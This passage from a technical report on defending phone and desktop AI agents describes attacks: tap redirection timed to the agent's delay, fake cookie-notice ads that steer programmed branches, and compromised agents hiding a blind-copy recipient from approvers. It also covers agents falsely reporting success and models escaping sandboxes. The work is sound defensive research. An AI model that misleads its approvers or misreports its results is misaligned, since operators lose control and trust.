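Liu and colleagues report that their checker cannot detect harm in typed text, including terminal commands. In the July laptop takeover, the danger was in the text the agent typed, so the checker would have checked at most a harmless tap on a message field. A coding assistant that runs a shell command doesn't click anything, so the checker would have no click to assess. The checker also assesses each click separately, so it can miss a harmful series of harmless-looking clicks.

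A check on host commands therefore has to examine the command. In one respect this is easier than checking a click, because a command usually names the program and files it will use. But a command that runs a script doesn't show what the script will do. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code exploited a similar gap: the program Claude wrote looked reasonable, but the hostile code was in another file.

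The second model in Claude Code's auto mode is an outside check of this kind. In the August tests, it let a hostile program run in some trials and blocked Claude's attempt to stop one in others. Moving the check outside the agent keeps the agent's misreadings out of the check, but the checker can still make mistakes.

### When the screen changes before the tap

A model that reads a screenshot perfectly can still press the wrong thing if the screen changes while the model is working. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, or TOCTOU. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, express it for an action a as

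Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Here s_c is the page when the agent looks at it, s_u is the page when the agent acts, and Bind gives the element or value that the action applies to. All ten open-source agents tested on web pages were vulnerable to at least one kind of change.

Agents that click at coordinates did worst when the layout moved. Agents that refer to an element in the page's code often pressed the right button even after it moved, and if the button was gone, the action usually failed harmlessly. But this didn't help when the button stayed in place and the information beside it changed. In one test, the agent was allowed to spend up to $600 on a ticket, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had decided to buy.

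An attacker can also cause the change on purpose. Qian, Qian and colleagues call this Action Rebinding in *Zero-Permission Manipulation* (2026). In their example, the operator asks the agent to write something in a notes app, and the app is malicious. The agent takes a screenshot and decides to tap the button for a new note. While the model is still working, the notes app opens a shopping app that has its purchase button in the same place, so the agent's tap buys something. Android lets one app open another without any sensitive permission.

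The researchers tested six Android agents, including AppAgent and Mobile-Agent-v3 from the July study. The average time between reading the screen and tapping ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task, which gave the malicious app more than enough time to interfere. Redirecting a single tap worked every time on all six agents. Across 15 tasks, such as sending a text message or uninstalling an app, the attack succeeded on at least 10 with every agent and on all 15 with two of them.

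The attacker had to learn in advance where the buttons would be and roughly how long the agent would take, and the operator had to give the agent a task in the malicious app. But under those conditions, the agent is fully a confused deputy, because the app couldn't send a text message itself and used an agent that could.

This attack is also the clearest weakness in the argument for better-trained models. The single-tap version contains no malicious instruction for the model to resist, and the model responds correctly to the screen it saw. A faster model would leave the attacker less time, but better judgment would not prevent that tap.

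Longer attacks rely on the agent's tendency to return to its task when it lands in an unexpected app. Each time it returns to the malicious app, the app can redirect another tap. Qian and colleagues found that restricting an agent to certain apps made these attacks easier because the agent went straight back.

### Looking again before acting

The obvious defense is to check the screen again just before the action. For browsers, Jiang and colleagues built a monitor that records relevant changes to the page while the model is working and cancels the action if it finds any. This cuts the vulnerable period from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. But the monitor relies on browser features, so it can't work on the rest of a desktop or phone.

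Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, compares screenshots instead. On ten desktop tasks, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took 6.51 seconds on average between look and click. Xu's software takes a second screenshot just before the click and makes the following checks, which together add less than 0.1 seconds:

1. It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click in the two screenshots, and cancels the click if their structure differs too much.
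2. It cancels the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels elsewhere on the screen have changed noticeably.
3. It looks for new windows with suspicious titles, such as ones containing "security" or "alert".

This check stopped the attack in all 180 trials. There were two kinds of attack: in 135 trials a new window appeared after the first screenshot, and in 45 a hidden window rose over the button. The check raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, though the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

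The defense failed against a third attack, in which a transparent element on a web page intercepted the click. The two screenshots looked the same, and the software stopped the attack in only one of 45 trials, by chance.

Xu did not test phones. A redirected tap of the kind in Action Rebinding should be easy to detect on a phone, because a different app fills the screen. But the stranger's notification in the packing-list example covers 6.6% of the screen, 33 times Xu's limit. The check would cancel a tap whenever such a message arrived, so a stranger could stall the agent by sending enough of them, though this is mostly a nuisance because the agent can look again. Hostile text on the screen from the start is a more serious problem, because it appears in both screenshots and they match.

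### Checking results that no screenshot shows

Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, points out that when every step is checked, false alarms add up over a long task, just as an attacker's chances of success do over repeated attempts. If a checker wrongly stops 5% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, a 25-step task has a 72.3% chance of at least one false alarm. Abrich therefore checks only the steps that change something, such as submitting a form or sending a message. If the task has three such steps, the chance falls to about 14%.

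A screenshot also can't show a closed mail folder, or a configuration file or saved record that isn't on screen. In 120 recorded desktop runs, a visual check at every step wrongly stopped all 63 successful runs. Calibrated visual checks at the state-changing steps wrongly stopped about a fifth of the successful ones, but caught fewer than a third of the 57 failures.

Abrich's software, CommitJIT, checks more than the screenshot. Before a state-changing step, it checks the action against written rules and the information supplied for the task. Afterwards it checks the result, for example by reopening the saved record, and hands the task to a person if it can't confirm that the result is right. The table shows its effect on silent errors, in which the agent reports success although the result is wrong or breaks a rule. A verified completion is a correct run that the software also confirmed.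 Without CommitJIT, every run that the agent declared finished counted as confirmed.

| Test | Silent errors, without and with CommitJIT | Verified completions, without and with CommitJIT |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-use safety, 20 tasks | 35.0% → 5.0% | 60.0% → 60.0% |
| Business records, 16 tasks | 31.3% → 0% | 68.8% → 81.3% |
| Healthcare administration, 52 runs | 61.5% → 1.9% | 38.5% → 11.5% |
| Clinical tasks, 12 tasks | 91.7% → 0% | 8.3% → 0% |

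The results in the first two rows are encouraging, although the samples are small and the drop in the second row could be chance. In the healthcare tests, CommitJIT avoided errors largely by not confirming the work, and on the clinical tasks it confirmed nothing. Abrich's company offers commercial services built on the software.

The paper corrects a result from its first version, in which agents without CommitJIT duplicated a record after a crash in 10 of 16 runs with one model and 11 of 16 with another. Those agents couldn't read the text on the page. When Abrich repeated the test with one of the models and let every agent read the page, none duplicated a record in 32 runs.

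Most of these tests measure mistakes rather than attacks, so they are indirect evidence about confused deputies. Reopening a record can reveal a wrong entry in time to correct it, but an email containing the operator's tax folder cannot be recalled, so such actions have to be checked beforehand. Some steps that seem only to read also need checking, because a request for a web page can carry private data in its address.

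### What a person has to be shown

Many products use a person as the outside check. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while running. They argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that follows.

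In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The compromised agent adds a blind copy to the attacker's address, then asks for approval with an otherwise accurate description that omits the copy. The researchers compared this description with an approval card that separate software generated from the actual email command. The card listed both recipients. They gave both versions to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the email when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card.

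The models caught 30% of all the attacks when given the agent's descriptions and 98% when given the cards. With the cards, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text that looked like a mistake.

In replays of 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, attacks got through 54% of the time when the approver saw a false description and 3% of the time when it saw the card. None of these experiments involved people, and the approver in the replays was a program that compared the card with the task more reliably than any person would. When the researchers simulated an approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, the card was no better than the description, because it still displayed that explanation. Removing the explanation from the card cut the share of attacks that got through from 54% to 5%.

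A card generated from the command works well for an email or a shell command, which contains the details that matter, but badly for a click. In the ScreenSwap case, the agent would ask the user to approve acknowledging an alert, the user would agree, and the click would reset the credentials. A card generated from the command would show only the position of the click. To be useful, the card has to name the button actually at that position, and it has to get that name from a source other than the altered screenshot.

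### Who decides when to ask

A model that decides when to request confirmation will do so only when it detects a risk. The model in ScreenSwap treats the button press as routine, so nothing prompts it to request confirmation. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of people supervising screen agents, reports a milder version of this problem. OpenAI's Operator agent requested confirmation before sensitive actions such as placing an order, but it chose between other valid options without consulting the user, which made manipulative default settings easier to miss.

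Kodathala and colleagues leave the decision about each action to a program on a separate machine. A written policy requires approval for certain actions, such as a message to a new recipient or a payment above a limit. Once a person approves an action, the program carries out its stored copy and ignores any later changes from the agent. In four of the eight existing approval systems where the researchers could measure it, the action could change after a person had approved it.

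The agent must also be unable to answer the question itself. Qian and colleagues showed six agents a phone dialog asking whether to delete files. The agents accepted it in 1 of 60 trials when it was unrelated to what they had just seen, but in 34 of 60 when the malicious app had first shown them a message that storage was full and needed clearing.

The design by Kodathala and colleagues sends the approval card to the user's phone on the assumption that the agent can't reach it, but here the agent operates that phone. The design also requires the phone to verify its user. A fingerprint would keep the agent out, but a PIN that the agent knows might not. Sending the card to another device would be safer.

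Some phones have a suitable dialog built in. Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation* describes one, available on supported devices since Android 9, that displays a short statement such as a request to send $500 to Jordan. If the person accepts, the app can sign the displayed text. According to the Android Open Source Project, even the phone's kernel can't alter the display or fake the person's input while the dialog is active, so taps sent over ADB should not count as acceptance.

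The signature proves that the person agreed to the statement, but what happens next may not match it. The Android Developers documentation warns that whoever receives the signature must not assume that other data sent with it matches the statement. If an agent wrote the statement from a falsified screen, the signature is secure but the description the person approved is false. For a laptop command, the software that will run the command should therefore write the statement.

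Even accurate prompts depend on someone reading them. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 66% of responses from people supervising an agent reported no manipulative design, compared with 59% when people did the tasks themselves. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions as the screen changed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found, in three user studies of how people check a computer-use agent's work, that people's built-in assumptions and their changing ideas of what counts as correct both made checking harder.

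An attacker can make this worse by having the agent send many requests. Kodathala and colleagues limited the number of requests, but flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated person who sometimes missed details. A coding assistant may run dozens of legitimate commands in an hour, so its policy has to allow most of them without a person's approval. In the AgentDojo replays, every attack that got past the card and the careful approver used an action the policy already allowed, such as fetching a web page.

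## The view that the agent's permissions should fall with what it reads

An approval policy usually allows the same commands whether a coding assistant has just read its operator's notes or a message from a stranger. On another view, an agent's permissions should depend on what it has read, so once it has read a stranger's words, it should be able to do only what the stranger could do.

### The British agency's argument

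David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, published an argument for this approach in December 2025. It begins with a comparison to SQL injection, an attack on database queries that dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010. A decade of breaches then led to better defaults, and the attack is now rare because the fix removes its cause.

Giving Hardy's compiler a separate capability for each job would have ended its confusion. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no internal division between instructions and data that a similar fix could enforce.

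Designers should therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model, and limit the damage. David C equates the possible damage with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. For a coding assistant connected to a phone, that means assuming that anyone who can message the operator might one day run commands in the laptop's shell.

Ordinary software has to enforce the limits, and it has to work the same way whatever the model does. David C warns against relying on filters for known attack phrases, which an attacker can reword endlessly, and against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. Logs of failed tool calls may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack, but not one who rehearses on a private copy of the agent.

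The argument predates most of the low attack rates that AI companies reported in 2026, but those rates don't refute it, because some attacks still succeed.

### The rule written as a set

David C takes a rule from a discussion on X between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". A model that reads outsiders' emails should not have access to privileged tools, because nobody would give a random outsider that access.

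The rule can be written as a set. Let A(p) be the actions that party p may take without the agent's help, and let s₁ to sₙ be the sources the agent has read so far. Then:

Permitted = A(operator) ∩ A(s₁) ∩ A(s₂) ∩ … ∩ A(sₙ)

The symbol ∩ means that only actions in both sets are allowed. The operator's set is always included because some sources have more rights than the operator. A company's administrator may be allowed to delete anyone's mailbox, but an employee's agent shouldn't gain that power by reading the administrator's email. Each new source can remove actions but never add them, much as one untrusted strip makes a whole screenshot untrusted.

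Suppose an operator asks a coding assistant to find a meeting time in a chat on the phone, then run a laptop script that adds it to a calendar. The chat includes a message from a stranger.

- A(operator) = {read the phone's screen, send messages as the operator, fetch web pages, run host commands}
- A(stranger) = {send messages to the operator, fetch web pages}
- Permitted after reading = {fetch web pages}

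The assistant can no longer run the script, even if the message is harmless and the model noticed nothing odd. It can run the script before it opens the chat, but the script then lacks the meeting time.

The rule has a gap because the one remaining action, fetching a public web page, can still leak private data. A stranger may fetch any public page, but the assistant's request for one can carry the contents of a private file it read before its permissions were lowered. The sets therefore have to specify both the action and the data it may send. Surapani and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email. A policy may allow each step separately, so the check has to consider both together.

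The rule also requires the agent's software to identify who wrote each piece of text it reads. A screenshot doesn't show this, so a cautious system would withdraw the agent's rights on the laptop as soon as the agent looked at the phone. A designer can get nearly the same protection by never giving those rights to the process that reads the phone, which is much easier to build than permissions that change during a task.

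### Whose permissions the agent misuses

Willison and Bista's rule treats the stranger as the party who lacks permission. Some researchers define a confused deputy differently and so propose a different remedy.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, reserve the term for an agent that uses its own permission for an authenticated user who lacks it. In their example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee can't open the personnel database, but the agent can, and it answers. With R as the list of who may access what, their condition is:

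(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

The proposed remedy is for the agent to act with the employee's permissions, which suits an assistant that many employees share. On a personal laptop, however, the authenticated user is the operator, who may already open the files, so the condition that the user lacks access to them doesn't hold. The remedy wouldn't help there either, because the agent already acts with the operator's permissions, and those are the ones the stranger wants to use.

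Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as an action that follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and doesn't serve the operator's task. An attack through a stranger's message would fit this definition. To detect it, software has to identify which input caused the action and who wrote that input. The researchers describe functions that would do this, but acknowledge that real systems can only approximate them.

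Gallo's four conditions don't require the requester to log in, so they can cover the stranger. The remedy depends on the operator's task rather than on the stranger's rights. The task selects a set of permissions, C₀, from everything the operator may do. Each later step may keep or drop permissions but not add any:

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. An agent asked to summarize a document starts with only the permission to do that. If the document contains an instruction to delete files, the agent may attempt the deletion, but the system should refuse because C₀ never included permission to delete.

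Reading a stranger's message doesn't shrink this set of permissions, so Gallo's approach is more convenient than Willison and Bista's rule but protects less. If the task lets the agent write to an expenses folder, a stranger could still get it to save a forged receipt there.

Gallo also proves that no system can combine all three of these properties:

- Permission checks ignore what caused an action.
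- The deputy holds permissions of its own, besides those that came with the request.
- No confused deputy can occur.

A request can lead the deputy to attempt an action that the deputy has permission to take but the requester does not. A check that ignores what caused the attempt can test only whether the deputy has permission, so it allows the action.

An ordinary laptop running an agent has the first two properties, so it can't have the third. Gallo would change the checks, because services in a large system usually need some permissions of their own. For an agent that only operates a phone, giving up the second property is more practical, because the agent doesn't need the laptop's files and its designer can withhold them.

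Even with better checks, the guarantee covers only actions that the system correctly traces back to the request. A misled agent might present an action that a stranger prompted as its own housekeeping, like the compiler recording its statistics. Gallo leaves that problem to future work.

Surapani and colleagues explicitly include requests that arrive inside content. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the job to a finance agent but doesn't pass on the read-only restriction. The payment service accepts the finance agent's valid credential because it can't detect that an email prompted the payment.

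They propose narrowing permissions at every handover and checking each tool call outside the model. They also favor capabilities, which would leave the finance agent with no spare permission to misuse. But none of the frameworks they reviewed used capabilities all the way from the user to the final service.

The last two accounts fit the laptop better, because the operator holds the permissions at risk there and the author of the text lacks them. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) includes the principle that an agent must not have more rights than the user who starts it. This stops an employee from using an agent to gain an administrator's rights, but it doesn't protect the employee from text written by a stranger. The principle also calls for narrow, time-limited permissions, which would help protect the employee.

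### Ways to give an agent less

A phone agent has to fetch screenshots, send taps and text, and call a model. Its designer can put these actions in a small process with no host shell. The process shouldn't run arbitrary ADB commands from the model, because ADB can also copy files from the laptop to the phone.

This protection depends on sound code. AppAgent's model had no tool for running host commands, but an unsafe command string let the July attack reach the laptop's shell. A second barrier around the process would limit the damage from such a flaw.

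| Limit | What a misled agent could still reach on the laptop |
|---|---|
| Phone-control process with no host shell | Nothing through its normal actions, but the operator's whole account if its code has a flaw |
| Separate system account | Files shared with that account or with every user |
| Container, which restricts programs to chosen resources | The files and network addresses in its policy |
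| Virtual machine, which runs its own operating system | Files copied into it or shared with it |
| Capability for one file | That file, if the process has no other access |

Containers usually share the laptop's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel may let a program escape. Virtual machines are harder to escape from but generally use more memory and take longer to start. The limits also work together, for example when an agent in a container receives a capability for one file outside the container.

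Suppose the task is to copy receipts from a phone chat into a spreadsheet. The operator chooses the spreadsheet in an ordinary file dialog, and trusted software opens it and gives the agent a handle to the open file. The agent never supplies a file name, so a hostile message can't substitute another file. The operator should choose before the agent reads the chat, because a hostile message could influence any file the agent suggests afterwards.

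For online services, Surapani and colleagues recommend capabilities that cover one object, expire quickly and apply to a single call. Permission to use "the email API" is too broad because it covers every recipient and message. Macaroons, a type of digital token, can carry restrictions on time, place and use, and each program that passes one on can add more. But Gallo notes that anyone who obtains a macaroon can use it for another purpose unless its restrictions tie it to the original request.

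### What Windows now offers

Microsoft has built several of these limits into Windows. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced "a separate standard account on your device" for agents that act on a user's behalf. Copilot Actions, which operates apps and files by clicking and typing, was the first to use it.

In December 2025 this was still a preview, off by default. Only an administrator could turn it on, and it was then on for every user of the computer. The agent had its own desktop in a separate Windows session. It could use any app installed for all users, open any folder that all users could open, and request access to six of the operator's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos.

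According to Microsoft, the operator could always allow this access, approve each request or never allow it. Each agent had its own setting, which covered all six folders. An agent given access to fetch one receipt from Downloads could therefore also read and change tax returns in Documents.

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) offer finer control. A developer or administrator lists the files and network addresses that a program may use, and Windows enforces the list. Microsoft introduced MXC in June 2026 and made it generally available on Windows 11 in October, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026).

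Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent may change the site's code and read the production server's configuration, but it may not edit the configuration. It can't alter these permissions, so an attempt to edit the configuration should fail whatever the model outputs. This is the intended design, not a test result.

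Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two kinds of container for the first release. Process isolation is for short jobs such as running code that a model has just written, and GitHub's Copilot CLI already uses it. Session isolation gives the agent its own account and keeps it away from the operator's desktop, clipboard and input devices. At first, session isolation supported only non-interactive sessions. Microsoft also planned containers based on small virtual machines, citing research on models that are learning to escape sandboxes.

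These products matter for phones because OpenClaw, one of the assistants that Google's ARTEMIS can connect to a phone, now runs core components in MXC on Windows. But a container protects the laptop only from what runs inside it. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an arrangement in which the agent runs in the operator's session and only its tool calls and code can run in containers. A phone-control tool running outside a container would still expose the operator's account if it had a flaw like AppAgent's. MXC can also enclose the entire agent, which is safer for one that reads a phone.

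Companies may have to wait to manage these containers centrally. Millward reported in October, in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026), that Microsoft would "soon" offer policies for doing so through Intune, its device-management service.

As Microsoft describes them, these limits follow David C's advice to constrain an agent with ordinary software, but they don't implement Willison and Bista's rule. People or policies set them, and they don't change when the agent reads a stranger's message.

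### Tasks that need a stranger's words

Willison and Bista's rule would stop most phone agents almost immediately if applied literally. A stranger has no right to use the operator's phone, so an agent that had read a stranger's message couldn't scroll to the next one. It also couldn't pay a bill it had read, because the biller has no right to make payments from the operator's account. Many other tasks depend on outside text.

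One way around this is to distinguish what people may do themselves from what they may cause. Gallo gives the example of a customer who can't operate a bank's systems but may cause a payment gateway to move money by buying something. Similarly, an operator who says "pay this bill" could let the biller's words determine the amount. Each source's set would then contain the actions it may cause during the task. Someone still has to decide what belongs in the set, and allowing any amount the biller writes would be too permissive.

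Siu and colleagues try to avoid such lists with a general exception that lets an agent follow an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the resulting action serves the operator's task. An agent cooking from a website's recipe may therefore set the oven to 350°F.

But the exception makes their condition on sources redundant. Their definition of a secure action already requires every action to serve the task, and any action that serves the task qualifies for the exception.

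In one example from Siu and colleagues, an agent ordering ingredients obeys an instruction on a recipe page about which payment method to use. They say this violates the source condition, although they accept that the purchase serves the task. Their formula for that condition would allow it. In practice, the exception requires judging whether each action serves the task. They suggest using formal rules or a language model for this, but the language model could also be confused.

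Fixed limits avoid much of the difficulty because they don't depend on who wrote the text the agent reads. An agent with one open spreadsheet and no shell can read any number of strangers' messages and still record the receipts. However, the operator has to know in advance what the task requires. The operator can know this for "copy these receipts into this spreadsheet", but not for "do whatever my manager's message asks", because the requirements depend on the message.

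A coding assistant that tests an app on a phone is harder to limit because it has to read the screen and then change code on the laptop. A container that holds only the app's project lets it do both and protects the operator's other files, but not the project itself. Such a container wouldn't have stopped the assistants in the Ghostcommit experiment, which copied secrets from a project into the same project's code.

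### Accounts that stay logged in on the phone

A sandbox on the laptop also leaves the phone exposed. Most people's phones stay logged in to email, chats and shops, and often to a bank. If a stranger gets the agent to forward a private chat, the agent does it with ordinary taps and runs no command on the laptop. Surapani and colleagues call sandboxing "necessary but incomplete" for a similar reason. A sandbox can block a command that deletes every file, but it can't check whether the user's task calls for a particular email.

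Microsoft's cloud computers for agents have the same limitation. In *Windows 365 for Agents*, Marcussen (2026) explains that an agent takes a virtual PC from a pool, does its task and returns the PC for the service to reset. Microsoft says the effect of an attack is contained to a disposable machine. In November, however, Microsoft began a preview that lets these agents use applications on a company's own servers. Resetting the virtual PC wouldn't correct a false entry the agent had made in one of those applications.

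In principle, Willison and Bista's rule covers the phone too, because a stranger may not send messages from the operator's account. But software would have to enforce the rule on every tap, and it can't block "Send" while allowing "Back" unless it knows which button the agent is about to press. The rule is easier to enforce if the agent has separate tools for reading and sending messages, because the software can then withdraw the sending tool once the agent has read a stranger's message.

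An operator can also limit what is on the phone, for example by connecting a spare one with only the apps the task needs. This works well for a developer checking a login screen with a test account. It doesn't help someone who wants an agent to answer personal messages or pay bills, because the agent needs the real accounts. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. For many people, a phone logged in to their main bank account would be such a system.

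## The view that the planner should not see untrusted content

An agent that loses permissions whenever it reads a stranger's message often can't finish its task. Under a different approach, the agent keeps its permissions, but the part of it that chooses what to do never sees the message.

Proponents of this view divide the work between two models. The planner sees the operator's request but never the screen, and writes a program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads the screen but has no tools. It returns only values, such as an amount or the position of a button, and ordinary software puts these into the program without showing them to the planner. A stranger's words can then affect a value, but they can't add or reorder steps. Security researchers call this guarantee control-flow integrity.

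### From two models to a program

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed this division for assistants that read email, partly to prevent confused deputy attacks. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The planner, which Willison calls the privileged model, requests the email and then a summary of it. A controller, which is ordinary software, fetches the email and stores it under a name such as VAR1. It passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and displays it to the user. The planner sees only the two names. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it but can't delete anything.

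Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories, software can check that the answer is on the list and then pass it to the planner, because such an answer cannot contain an instruction.

Willison also called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the planner undoes the protection.

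In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness and proposed a system called CaMeL to address it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the weakness with a request to send Bob a document he asked for at a meeting. Bob's address is in the meeting notes, so the quarantined model has to extract it. Hostile text in the notes can make that model return the attacker's address instead. The planned steps then run unchanged and send the document to the attacker.

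Tymshare's compiler failed in much the same way. It ran as written, and the customer supplied only a file name. Control-flow integrity alone therefore doesn't prevent a confused deputy.

CaMeL's planner writes its program in a restricted form of Python. For the earlier task of copying a packing list from a phone to a laptop, the program might read:

```
screen = take_screenshot()
items = ask_quarantined("Copy out the packing list", screen)
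write_file("packing.txt", items)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and records which values each value came from. Here `items` came from the screen, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. Rules then determine what each tool may do with untrusted values. One rule might allow them in a file's contents but not in its name. In Bob's case, the rule allows the document to be sent only to an address the user already trusts, and otherwise requires asking the user. CaMeL's "capabilities" are tags that record a value's source and who may read it. They differ from the unforgeable references that would have protected Tymshare's billing file.

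Someone has to write and update these rules, and users can tire of answering the questions the rules generate. The interpreter also can't make an unsafe tool safe. If a program typed a stranger's text through AppAgent's unrepaired typing function, the laptop's shell could still run part of that text as a command.

### Planning for a screen the planner has never seen

CaMeL suits tools whose names describe what they do, such as one that sends an email. The effect of a click, however, depends on what is at that position on the screen. An ordinary screen-reading agent therefore looks at the screen before every action, but CaMeL's planner must not look at it.

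Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to this kind of agent. They argue that a planner can predict most of what might be on the screen at each point in a task. Their planner therefore writes one long program, with a branch for each situation it expects, before any model reads the screen. Each part of the program follows a pattern called observe-verify-act:

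1. **Observe.** The program asks the quarantined model to describe the screen.
2. **Verify.** A separate model call compares the description with a condition the planner wrote in advance, such as "a website is open", and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. The program chooses its next branch accordingly.
3. **Act.** The program asks for the position of an element, such as the website's search box, and clicks there.

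In one example, the task was to browse a database of natural products. GPT-5 wrote separate branches for a browser showing a website, a browser showing an empty tab, and a desktop with no browser open. It also planned several ways to dismiss a cookie notice on each new page.

Programs like this are much longer than those CaMeL needs for AgentDojo, the text-only benchmark. The table gives averages per program.

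| | AgentDojo | Computer use, without the pattern | Computer use, with observe-verify-act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |

In any one run, roughly half of the planned calls are never made, because they are for situations that don't arise. But with this extra planning, the protected agent solved 35 of 60 tasks, compared with 11 without it, when given three plans per task. An unprotected agent running UI-TARS, a small open model, had already solved all 60.

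### How much performance the design keeps

Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. The figure comes from 109 tasks that an unprotected agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. The protected agent was given five plans per task, and at least one plan worked on 62 of the tasks. With one plan per task, it solved 31, or 28%.

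The lower figure is the better guide to ordinary use. Researchers can reset a benchmark after a failed plan, but on a real phone the agent may already have sent a message or paid a bill. The paper also reports a 19% improvement for UI-TARS, but that figure compares a protected agent given three plans with an unprotected agent given one attempt. With one attempt each, the protected agent solved 51 of 339 tasks and the unprotected agent solved 60.

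Newer models may do better, because success depended mainly on the planner. With the same planner, three quite different screen-reading models solved 39, 40 and 41 of the 60 tasks. GPT-5 did best of the nine planners tested, and much stronger models have appeared since. However, no planner can write the steps in advance if they are in the untrusted text, as when an operator asks an agent to follow the instructions in a message.

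The researchers also tried calling the planner before every action while still hiding almost everything on the screen from it. This version solved 40 of the 60 tasks with five attempts, one task more than the single long program. But it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, compared with 1.88 times for the single program.

### Branch steering

A stranger's message may influence which of a program's existing steps run, though it can't add new ones. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. False visual cues lead the quarantined model to give a wrong answer, and the program then takes a branch or clicks a position that suits the attacker. CaMeL's rules about data might catch some of these cases, but the researchers left the rules out because a click provides too little information to apply them.

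Their main example uses cookie notices. Almost any plan for a web task includes a step to find and accept one. The attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The quarantined model returns the advertisement's position, the program clicks there, and the browser opens the attacker's website, all through steps the planner had approved.

The researchers tested two defenses that stop the program when an answer looks suspicious. One compares the answer with the web page's code. It caught 6 of 10 attacks that used ordinary banner advertisements but stopped 4 of 17 harmless tasks. The other uses an independent model to check the screenshot and the answer. It caught 5 of 10 attacks that used advertisements with their own code and stopped 3 of the 17 harmless tasks.

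A second attack bypassed both defenses. The researchers adjusted the pixels of an advertisement until UI-TARS clicked the wrong link and generated a plausible reason for the click. This method requires access to the model's internal workings, which are public for open models such as UI-TARS but not for most commercial ones.

The possible harm depends on what the plan already contains. A single wrong answer can send the agent to a hostile website. To steal money, the attacker needs a plan that includes a payment and at least two wrong answers that fit together, such as one about the recipient and one about the position of the confirm button. To steal data, the attacker needs a plan in which the agent reads something and then sends something.

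This makes the laptop safer. The packing-list program writes to one named file and runs no commands, so the worst a stranger can do is corrupt the list. A plan that reads the operator's documents and then emails one of them is far more vulnerable.

### A new program before each action

A planner that can't look at the screen has to guess what will be there. *Secure-CUA*, published in October 2026 by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Google, instead gives the planner a screen with the untrusted parts covered and lets it plan one action at a time. Each action goes through the following steps:

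1. Software covers every untrusted region with a numbered block. A label on the block gives the type of element and roughly how much text it contains, but none of the text.
2. The planner reads the operator's instruction, the masked screen and a record of earlier steps from which the software has removed untrusted text. It writes a short program that will produce a single action.
3. The program may ask questions about the masked regions. An isolated model answers each question and sees only the region concerned, plus any region that encloses it. The answer must have the form the program specified, such as yes or no, a number, or text.
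4. The program produces its action, for example typing some text into a named field.
5. A separate model finds that field on the masked screen, without seeing the text.
6. The software checks that the screen has not changed and that the field accepts typing. Then it inserts the text and acts.

The planner never sees free text from a masked region. The program can use that text only to check whether it matches a phrase the planner wrote, to type it into a field, or to give it to the operator as the final answer. The program can choose among the planner's prepared actions based on a match, but it can't use the text itself to describe a button to click. Once the agent has typed the text somewhere, the software masks it there too, so the planner can't see it on the next screen.

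The paper calls this bounded endorsement. Endorsement means explicitly allowing a piece of untrusted data to influence a trusted action in a stated way. It is bounded here because the planner decides which data to use, and how, before the software retrieves any.

### The two integrity conditions

The paper's main example is a shopkeeper, Bob, who asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. The page also has a Title field and an advertisement. The review contains an instruction to paste it into the Title field instead.

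An unprotected agent could make two errors. It might obey the review and choose the Title field, or it might correctly choose the Description field but click in the Title field because the advertisement misled it about where to click. *Secure-CUA* defines a separate condition to rule out each error.

Generation integrity means that untrusted content influences the agent's choice of action only in the ways the planner allowed. In slightly simplified notation:

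Generate(I, H, o_T, o_U) = f_act(o_T, f_end(o_U))

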